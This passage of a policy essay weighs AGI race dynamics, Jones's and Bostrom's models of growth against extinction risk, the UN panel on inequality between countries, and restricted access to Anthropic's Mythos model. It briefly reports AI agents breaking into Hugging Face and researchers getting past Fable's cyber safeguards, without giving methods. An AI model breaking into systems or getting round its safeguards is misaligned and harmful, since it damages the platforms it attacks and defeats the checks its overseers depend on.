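The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling and prevented Chinese companies from using chips in foreign data centres. It has also curbed distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. American models are one to two years ahead, and their lead is growing. In the other, the United States has done little, Chinese models are a few months behind, and China is selling cheap, adequate systems worldwide. Anthropic warns that such a close race would push companies in both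 countries to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

That last point agrees with the game models, in which a leader with a larger lead can put more effort into safety. But a lead helps only if the leader gives up some of it for safety, and in Anthropic's good scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, so little of it has been given up. Anthropic also expects a large lead to give Washington leverage for cooperation on safety, but China might well race harder if it sees the United States trying to lock in an advantage. The test results are real evidence of a difference in how carefully companies protect against misuse. They are weaker evidence about control of the models themselves, and an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face a few months later.

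In practice, leadership by "democracies" also means leadership by the United States. In the companies' plans, other countries are mostly allies and customers. Lehane proposed sorting them into three tiers. Countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and keep American chips from leaking to China would get broad access, countries with a record of leaks would face tighter conditions, and China and its close partners would get nothing. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips and benefits among its members, making it less and less attractive for other countries to stay out. This could spread AI widely, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. Until then, a poor country's share of the benefits would depend partly on its foreign policy.

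### Weighing growth against extinction

Even if every premise is true, someone still has to compare the gains with the danger. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, did so with a small economic model. Each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* and carries a probability *δ* that everyone dies. Let *v*(*c*) be the value of a year of life to someone who consumes *c* a year, measured in years of that person's consumption. Another year of AI is then worth the risk as long as

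*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*.

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with extra income. The best time to stop is when consumption reaches the level *c\** at which

*v*(*c\**) = *g*/*δ*.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6. Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, *g*/*δ*, is then 10, and people should keep using the AI until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

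How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists represent by *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if *γ* is 3, a quarter as much.

| *γ* | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
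| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Depending on *γ*, the same facts can justify accepting a one-in-three chance of killing everyone or almost no risk. When *γ* is 2, money can raise a person's well-being only up to a limit, and by Jones's numbers the average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. Unlimited wealth would increase that person's well-being by only a sixth, which isn't worth a large risk of extinction.

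The answer also depends heavily on the risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* drops to 5. Life in the United States is already worth more than that, so the best choice is never to start, for any of these values of *γ*. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody has measured the true risk.

His second model treats AI as a single gamble and adds medical advances. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking, depending on what AI brings if it goes well.

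| If AI goes well | *γ* near 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, same death rate | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption, same death rate | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In this model, extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does, and they can be weighed directly against the chance of being killed by AI. For anyone who thinks *γ* is 2 or more, even unlimited abundance adds little, so the companies' case depends almost entirely on medicine. It then matters a great deal whether the big medical gains need AGI, or whether specialised systems could deliver many of them with less danger.

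Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added this option to the model, and corrected calculations in 2025 showed that a pause is sometimes best. Jones also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, since extinction would also mean no future generations.

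The people who decide whether to deploy AGI also have interests of their own. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. So a developer could choose a level of risk that is rational for itself but too high for everyone else.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

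Bostrom asks a similar question about time instead of money. He compares building AGI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die anyway. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AGI often use.

His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy if

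(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work prevents more expected deaths than the year itself costs. If the risk at the start is *p*, safety work reduces it at a rate *r*, and the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before AGI and *m*₁ after it, the best delay is

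(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. These are the results with Bostrom's values for the death rates.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

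In this model, slow progress on safety favours launching at once because waiting reduces the risk so little, while with very fast progress a short wait is enough. When the risk that everyone dies falls by 10% a year, any wait ends once that risk is down to 19%.

One simplification makes waiting look more harmful than it is. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people aren't yet old. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the lower rate raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less allowing for people ageing while they wait. The case for hurrying in this version of the model therefore depends heavily on how it handles age.

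In Bostrom's more complicated versions, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, and expecting a much better life after AGI shortens it. In the version he seems to find most useful, safety work is most productive after AGI is built but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to move quickly until that point and then pause for months or a few years.

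Bostrom gives reasons to fear a pause at other times. An early pause might achieve nothing and discredit later ones. It might also move the work into military projects or less careful countries, or let computing power accumulate so that progress jumps when work resumes. But the pause he prefers, just before deployment, comes when the game models suggest that restraint is hardest. A developer can pause then only if it has a lead to give up, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. If all developers move quickly until that point, several may reach it together, and each will worry about deploying last.

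The models also count only people who are alive now, giving no weight to future generations. That is a striking choice for Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasized future people. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied to critics that he doesn't think this view is correct all things considered, only that it deserves some weight. Governments, too, seldom plan for people who might live thousands of years from now. But anyone who gives future people substantial weight will usually want to wait longer, because extinction would prevent those people from ever existing, while a delay of a few years would make little difference to them.

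### From the total to each person

Both models average over humanity. Jones assumes that everyone gets the same growth, and Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same chance of a very long life. But the total benefit can rise even if many people lose, so the companies need a further argument to show that the gamble is good for everyone it affects.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want AGI sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore speed up development. Jones likewise expects people in the poorest countries to accept more risk for the sake of growth.

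Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk only if the growth reaches them. In Jones's first model, with *γ* at 2 and AI that brings 10% growth, an average American should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year, and someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%. If AI raises the poorer person's consumption by only 2% a year, their limit falls to 0.8%, below the American's.

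Unequal access matters less when the medical gains are very large. Suppose someone has only an even chance of receiving Bostrom's treatment if AI goes well, and otherwise has the usual 40 years left. The highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 94%, so even someone among the last to get access could rationally want a race that offered a realistic prospect of living for centuries. If the treatment adds just 20 years, the highest acceptable risk falls from 33% to 20%, so access matters more.

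The developers have reasons to expect the benefits to spread. Lehane says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two years. Amodei points out that health campaigns wiped out smallpox everywhere and that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without charity. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving. His economic "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in the developing world. Ten years of that would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to about $12,000, roughly China's level today.

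Falling prices are good evidence that poor countries will get useful AI, but weaker evidence that they will catch up, because the price falls for a fixed level of ability while the best models keep improving. A clinic may need only last year's model, but a bank needs this year's if its attackers have it. Amodei was less confident that AI would reduce inequality than that it would produce cures. He wrote that those behind "won't fully catch up, at least not in the first few years", and that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. By June 2026 he was warning that economies could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". The United Nations panel's findings on adoption suggest that this worry applies between countries as well as within them.

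Even if developing AGI offered everyone good odds, that would not settle who is entitled to take the risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström grants that requiring the agreement of everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations match what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

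A majority that voted for caution would be deciding for patients who can't wait. But Bostrom's own comparison with surgery weakens his argument, because a surgeon who is sure that an operation will help still has to ask the patient. Here there are eight billion patients, and most of them have no way to refuse. Bostrom could fairly reply that his paper is about prudence and recommends no particular policy, but then the paper can't by itself justify anyone's decision to go ahead.

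### Whether to build AI, and how

The most useful objection to weighing benefits against risks in this way comes from a developer. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that people often picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their models and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

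The companies have to show that building AGI quickly would be better than building it more carefully a little later, not just better than never building it. The later AGI would bring most of the same cures. Suppose the chance that AGI kills everyone is 10%, and two years of extra work would cut it to 5%. On Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, the delay would cause the deaths of at most 1.5% of the people now alive, while the extra work would save an average of 5% of them. If the chance were 2% to begin with and the same work halved it, the delay could cause more deaths than the work prevented, at least if future generations don't count.

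This is roughly how Amodei can praise AI's benefits, reject a halt and still call for pacing. It also makes other governments' complaint more precise, since they lack influence over particular choices inside a few companies. Amodei accepts that society "must have a say" in how the technology is used. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would make that judgement itself.

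## The United Nations panel's warning about inequality between countries

In July 2026 the United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned that the technology may reinforce existing inequalities. Companies argue for AGI by adding up its benefits for the whole world, and their case is weaker if most of the gains stay in a few countries. Many governments fear that the gap between countries will never close, a stronger claim that needs more evidence. A gap that lasts thirty years is a reason to help the countries that are behind, while a permanent one might be a reason to slow the race.

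### The panel and its evidence

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 to serve for three years in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. The members summarise existing research every year but don't recommend policies. Their mandate excludes military AI, so their report leaves out one of the main ways a lead in AI could become permanent.

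The panel wrote the report in about three months. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the best-known body of this kind, takes six to seven years over each assessment, which allows an extensive review of drafts, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. AI changes too quickly for such a long process. The panel calls the problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

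The panel's figures on who builds AI are fairly reliable, since researchers can count models and estimate the size of data centres. Its evidence on jobs and incomes is much more limited and comes mostly from the United States, Europe and English-language uses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose work the panel cites, found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had dropped by roughly 15% relative to other workers. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19%, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Neither result is much of a guide to AI's effects in Ghana or Bangladesh. Forecasts for the whole economy vary even more, from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

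Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, doubt whether readers can trust the panel to be impartial. They note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They also say it is unclear whether governments can alter the panel's text. They object that the panel plays down disagreements among its members, and that it draws on developers' tests of their own models despite warning against relying on them. They would like a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding and a published account of minority views. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum sat on the United Nations body that recommended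 creating the panel.

These criticisms weaken the findings on inequality less than those on what AI can do. The counts of models and computing power come mainly from universities and independent researchers. Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel gives catastrophic risk more attention than structural inequality. Such a bias would probably have led the panel to understate the gap between countries. The omission of members' disagreements matters more here, because outsiders cannot tell how many of the 40 members expect the gap to last.

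### When a gap becomes permanent

Many poor countries have been catching up with rich ones over the past half-century by growing faster, according to *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), a press release from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP fears that AI could reverse this progress, and cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. According to its *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), there was almost no income gap between the world's regions in 1800, but the industrial powers were far ahead by 1900.

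A hypothetical example shows how much the length of the advantage matters. Suppose one country's income per person is ten times another's. Without AI, the richer country grows by 2% a year and the poorer one by 5%.

| What AI adds to annual growth | Years until the poorer country catches up |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 |
| 2 points in the richer country and 1 in the poorer, for ten years | 83 |
| 2 points in the richer country and 1 in the poorer, permanently | 121 |
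| 4 points in the richer country and 1 in the poorer, permanently | Never |
| 2 points in both, permanently | 81 |

A ten-year advantage for the richer country delays catching up by less than four years. A permanent advantage of the same size delays it by 42 years, and a large enough permanent advantage prevents it altogether. In every row where AI adds to growth, the poorer country ends up richer than it would have been without AI. A wider gap alone therefore doesn't prove that its people are worse off, though it can still harm the country, for example by weakening its position in negotiations or its defences against better-equipped attackers.

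So the case for a permanent gap needs two things. Rich countries must gain more from AI, and something must keep that advantage going.

### How an early lead could sustain itself

Computing power and talent are already concentrated in a few places. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to Stanford University figures cited by the United Nations panel. At several points in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, as Nvidia does in AI chip design. The largest American cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026, about five times as much as in 2023 and roughly three times the combined spending of the rest of the world. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, found that 100 companies account for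 over 40% of business spending on research and development. Most of these companies are in the United States and China (UN Geneva, 2025). Countries without their own infrastructure find it harder to keep the engineers they train.

These measurements describe the present and don't show that newcomers can't get in. China is now second in AI, though it was still poor when the United States already led the world in computing. Two of the near-monopolies belong to companies outside both countries. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. But entering has become much more expensive since China started, and few countries can afford it alone.

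Because production is concentrated, much of the revenue from AI goes to a few firms. By the panel's figures, the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026. The panel adds that firms everywhere may have to pay high prices for AI if a few suppliers dominate the market. It also says that countries that depend on taxing wages could lose tax revenue if income shifts from workers to the owners of AI.

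Whether a country loses overall depends on what its displaced workers earn next. Suppose a Kenyan bank replaces clerks who cost $50,000 a month with a foreign AI service that costs $20,000. The bank saves $30,000 and the clerks lose $50,000. If the clerks find other work that pays $25,000 in total, Kenya as a whole is $5,000 a month better off, although the clerks are much worse off. The country gains whenever the clerks' new earnings exceed the fee that goes abroad, so cheaper AI and plentiful jobs both make a gain more likely.

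Now suppose that the clerks worked in Nairobi for a London bank. The bank keeps the saving, while Kenya loses $50,000 of export income, recovers $25,000 when the clerks find other work, and is $25,000 worse off. A lower price for AI no longer helps Kenya, and gives foreign customers another reason to switch. Countries that have grown by doing office work and answering telephones for richer ones are therefore most vulnerable in their service exports. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation of UNDP's main report on AI and inequality between countries, warns that automation threatens call centres and factories, the usual routes to development. It names Viet Nam and the Philippines as economies that could lose jobs without having the public money to limit the harm, while rich countries can pay for retraining.

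That warning is a forecast. The measured fall in employment among young Americans doesn't test it, because the United States mostly buys such services from poorer countries. Companies might also close expensive call centres at home and move the remaining work to cheaper countries, so a country that exports these services could gain work for some years before losing it. According to UNDP figures from a recent sample, 4.7% of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation by AI, compared with 2.4% of men's. Exposure means only that AI could take over much of the work in a job, and the figures don't measure job losses.

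Broader definitions of exposure give much larger numbers. UNCTAD says that AI could affect up to 40% of the world's jobs, but "affect" includes making workers more productive. *Gen-AI*, a 2024 paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. The poorest countries therefore have less to lose from automation at first, but also fewer jobs in which AI could raise output. Middle-income countries that export services may be in the most difficult position because they have many exposed jobs and limited means to retrain people.

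A lead in AI need not last, since followers can copy and leaders run out of easy improvements. But recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, could keep leaders from running out. The United Nations panel says developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. In a test of AI research engineering, AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats those results as a minimum because newer models are better.

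When progress speeds up, a constant delay leaves a country further behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines about 40 tests into one index of what the best models can do. The index rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 afterwards. A country that always used year-old models would therefore have been about 8 points behind the frontier before the change and 15 after it. The cause of the acceleration can't be determined from the index, because developers were buying far more chips and finding new training methods at the same time. Its points also don't translate directly into income, and shortages of energy and good data could slow the leaders down. This part of the argument matters most to whether the gap becomes permanent, but it has the least direct evidence, since nobody has yet measured a lead between countries that grew because AI did the research.

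Cerutti and colleagues (2025), also at the IMF, combine several of these influences in *The Global Impact of AI*. Their model of the world economy accounts for how exposed each country's industries are to AI, how well prepared the country is to adopt it, and its access to data and technology. They estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would reduce the difference but probably not remove it. They forecast unequal gains, but they don't predict that poor countries will lose income or that they can never catch up.

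### The Invisibility Hypothesis

People could also lose out even if nobody automates their work. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) considers a world in which AI decides who gets loans, contracts, insurance and public help. Such systems need identities they can check and transactions they can trace. The paper calls people who can supply these "machine-legible" and the rest economically invisible. For example, a market trader who deals in cash may run a sound business but have no records to prove it.

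A lender's AI system may turn her down because it can't verify her income. Without a loan, she can't grow her business or open the kind of account that would create a record, so her next application looks no better. Wholesalers and insurers that use similar systems might turn her down too. No machine has replaced her at her stall, but she takes less and less part in the wider economy. Many people could be in her position. Informal work makes up an estimated 88% of jobs in India and close to 60% in Indonesia, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*.

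Lechuga López and Lara describe three futures. In the best, a child in a remote village has the same access to expert teaching and diagnosis as one in a rich city. In the worst, the leading economies need neither the labour nor the markets of poor countries, only some of their land and minerals. Colonial powers exploited people but depended on their work, so those people had some power to resist by withholding it. A fully automated economy might not depend on people in poor countries at all. Lechuga López and Lara think the most likely future is between these two, with today's inequalities slowly deepening. They expect wealthy people in poor countries to do well from AI, so the divide would be within countries as well as between them.

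Their paper argues its case without new data, and the evidence elsewhere is mixed. Schellekens warns that people without digital identities risk automatic exclusion from welfare programmes. But UNDP reports that AI credit scoring in Mongolia has brought nearly 4,000 businesses more than $70 million in small loans, an average of about $17,500 each. Some of these businesses might have failed a conventional bank's checks. Banks turned informal traders away long before AI, and a system that uses phone payments or harvest data may identify good borrowers whom a loan officer would miss. Researchers could test the hypothesis by tracking loan applications from informal businesses before and after lenders adopt AI.

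Visible workers aren't necessarily safe either. According to the paper, AI is likely to displace standardised office work early, because its inputs and outputs are already in a form that software can handle. Call-centre workers are highly visible in this sense. A government that helps informal workers build formal records might therefore protect them from exclusion while making some of their work easier to automate. This risk doesn't justify leaving them without records, but it means digital inclusion isn't enough on its own.

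### Evidence that poorer countries can keep up

AI has spread unusually fast, reaching 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries, according to UNDP. Since those countries have roughly 85% of the world's people, about one person in eight there uses AI, compared with more than one in four in developed countries. This gap is smaller than the income gap, but the differences between individual countries can be much larger. In some rich countries two-thirds of people use AI tools, while in many of the poorest the share is close to 5%.

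People in poorer countries tend to be hopeful about AI. In a UNDP survey of 21 countries, 64% of respondents expected AI to improve productivity, and the share was 70% in countries with low or medium levels of development, according to Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*. This hope isn't evidence of future growth, but it suggests that a government asking for slower development of frontier AI may have voters who want more AI soon.

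Open-weight models give such countries more independence. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, lets anyone download, adapt and run the model on their own machines. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the developer can't later withdraw access, as it can with a model it runs on its own servers. The United Nations panel describes uses in crop forecasting and medical imaging. A country can also benefit from local knowledge without having its own frontier model. The panel reports that an AI health assistant in one national health app correctly assessed 93% of patients at first contact, compared with 85% for a comparable foreign product.

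This independence has limits. Somebody else still pays for the original training and decides whether to release the next model. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and the developer can't see or stop misuse. If future models are dangerous enough, governments and companies may stop releasing them openly, which would remove one of the best ways to catch up. The cautious states have an interest in both safety and equality, which can conflict here.

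AI tools far less powerful than AGI have already produced measured benefits in medicine. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme prevented blindness because a network of clinics treated the patients it identified. In Kenya, studies found better outcomes when health workers had AI support.

Other evidence shows that access to AI does not always bring benefits. In a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test. A version that gave hints and guided students through the steps raised practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results. Translation errors can be more dangerous. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a system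 translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

Past technologies followed a similar pattern. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), whose work Schellekens cites, found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that over two centuries new technologies reached poor countries with ever shorter delays, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people used them grew. This is probably the best reply to optimism based on user numbers. A student who asks a chatbot for help once a week and a company that has reorganised its business around AI both count as users.

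### Would a slowdown help poorer countries?

The United Nations panel distinguishes access to AI from adoption, and adoption from economic results. Poor countries often fall behind at the later stages because they lack skills, data, electricity or institutions. A slowdown in frontier AI development wouldn't remove these obstacles. Between a quarter and a third of people are still offline, depending on whether one uses the panel's figure or António Guterres's. UNDP reports that fewer than one in five rural residents in Asia and the Pacific can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. But AI that people can talk to in their own language might make that skill less important.

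Rich countries would also use the extra time from a pause. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Many firms are now at a similar stage with AI. If the best models stopped improving, companies in rich countries would keep reorganising around the ones they have, and the income gap between countries could grow.

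In the example of the two invented countries, if AI permanently adds two percentage points to growth in the richer country and one in the poorer, the poorer country takes 121 years to catch up. A two-year slowdown that removed both gains would shorten this to 120 years, but leave the poorer country's income about 2% lower by the end of the slowdown. If the poorer country also used those two years to become as good at benefiting from AI as the richer one, it would catch up in 81 years. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the new capacity, since building it without a slowdown would make catching up take only about eight months longer.

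Equality is therefore a weak reason for slowing down unless countries have a deadline for catching up. People who fear recursive self-improvement think there may be one. If AI does most research and much of the world's office work in a few years, the leaders may need other countries' workers and markets less, and have less reason to offer them good terms. Schools, power grids and testing agencies built after that might come too late to help. Even a two-year delay could then be valuable to countries that used it to prepare, but for the others it would only postpone the point at which the gap became permanent.

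Poorer countries could reasonably support a ceiling on what models can do but oppose a ban on training any new frontier model, even if both forms of slowdown made the world equally safe. The ban would leave today's leaders with the best systems and forbid everyone else to build equals, while the ceiling would allow others to reach the leaders' level and give them time to do so.

Participation in international talks on AI can grow faster than the technical capacity to govern it. In 2025 UN Geneva reported that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were missing from discussions of AI governance. By July 2026, Stokel-Walker notes, 163 countries were sending delegations to the United Nations meeting in Geneva. Testing a frontier model, however, takes specialists whom most governments don't employ. Schellekens proposes a five-year plan that begins with electricity, internet access and basic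 training in the first year, adds computing power and data centres in the second, and leaves mature regulation and lasting finance to years three to five. The one or two years of delay that Amodei has discussed would cover less than half of this plan, and even the first year's schedule looks optimistic for countries where many people lack electricity.

Money spent quickly can also go to waste. UNDP cites One Laptop per Child, which delivered computers to schools that lacked enough trained teachers, local teaching material or reliable internet connections. Many of the laptops went unused. UNDP recommends investing in people first and sharing the expensive parts, for example through a cloud for AI research that South-East Asian countries would run together.

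The institutions that would pay for such work hardly exist yet. Guterres said in July 2026 that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a United Nations network to build AI skills, and that he would soon recommend how to set up a Global Fund for AI (Global Issues, *Guterres: AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'*, 2026). Developers can slow down for safety without waiting for this fund, but governments that want a slowdown to reduce inequality would first have to agree on what to build during it and who will pay.

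## Restricted models and who gets access to them

Poor countries lag in AI mainly because they lack money, skills and infrastructure. In April 2026 restricted access became another obstacle, including for rich countries, because a developer had a model that most of the world could not buy at any price.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had built the model, Claude Mythos Preview, for general use but found that it could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Whoever finds such a flaw first can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic therefore withheld the model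 from general release and gave access to organisations that could make the repairs, an approach that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls "differential access".

All 11 outside partners that Anthropic named are American, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use in total, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up from earlier models. According to 5paisa's *India Among Countries Granted Access To Anthropic’s Advanced Cyber Security AI Model*, the first rollout covered only the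 United States and Britain.

Officials elsewhere objected within weeks. Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, wanted to prevent misuse but said "all relevant institutions should have access", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said her government was in talks with Washington and Anthropic, according to cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

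OpenAI then offered the European Commission its own new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Competition between developers led to Europe being offered a tool that one developer had withheld out of caution, but it also makes such caution hard to keep up.

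The White House opposed adding more users in the spring, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which summarises a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Officials reportedly worried about security, and also that new users would leave too little computing power for the US government's own use of the model.

On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. India is the only developing country of the 14, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

 

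Organisations offered access to a restricted model could not always use it immediately. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join the programme, but Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that Anthropic and ENISA were still negotiating secure arrangements.

### A public version and a sudden shutdown

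On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which passes sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains. Early data showed that at least 95% of Fable sessions did not use the weaker model, according to Fortune (2026).

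This arrangement gives excluded countries most of a frontier model's capabilities, but it helps them least with security. A request to look for flaws in a hospital's software may come from the hospital or from someone planning to attack it. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so defenders lost some help too.

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreigner, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. When Anthropic repeated the work, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer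 Moonshot. If that is right, the order withheld little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the results.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but says the process should be transparent and set out in law. The legal basis for the directive was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had long not treated remote use of software as an export. The law firm knew of no precedent for applying export controls to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

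### The "trusted partners" idea

The shutdown came three days before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* that the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. These partners could be countries or companies, and could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Most of the talks were with Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, who had signed the order against Anthropic. Washington would therefore decide whether other governments got access.

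Emmanuel Macron, the French president, appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy US AI if it might stop working at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). France also worried that allies would have to protect power, water and hospitals without the best tools, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, went further, saying the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", The National reported.

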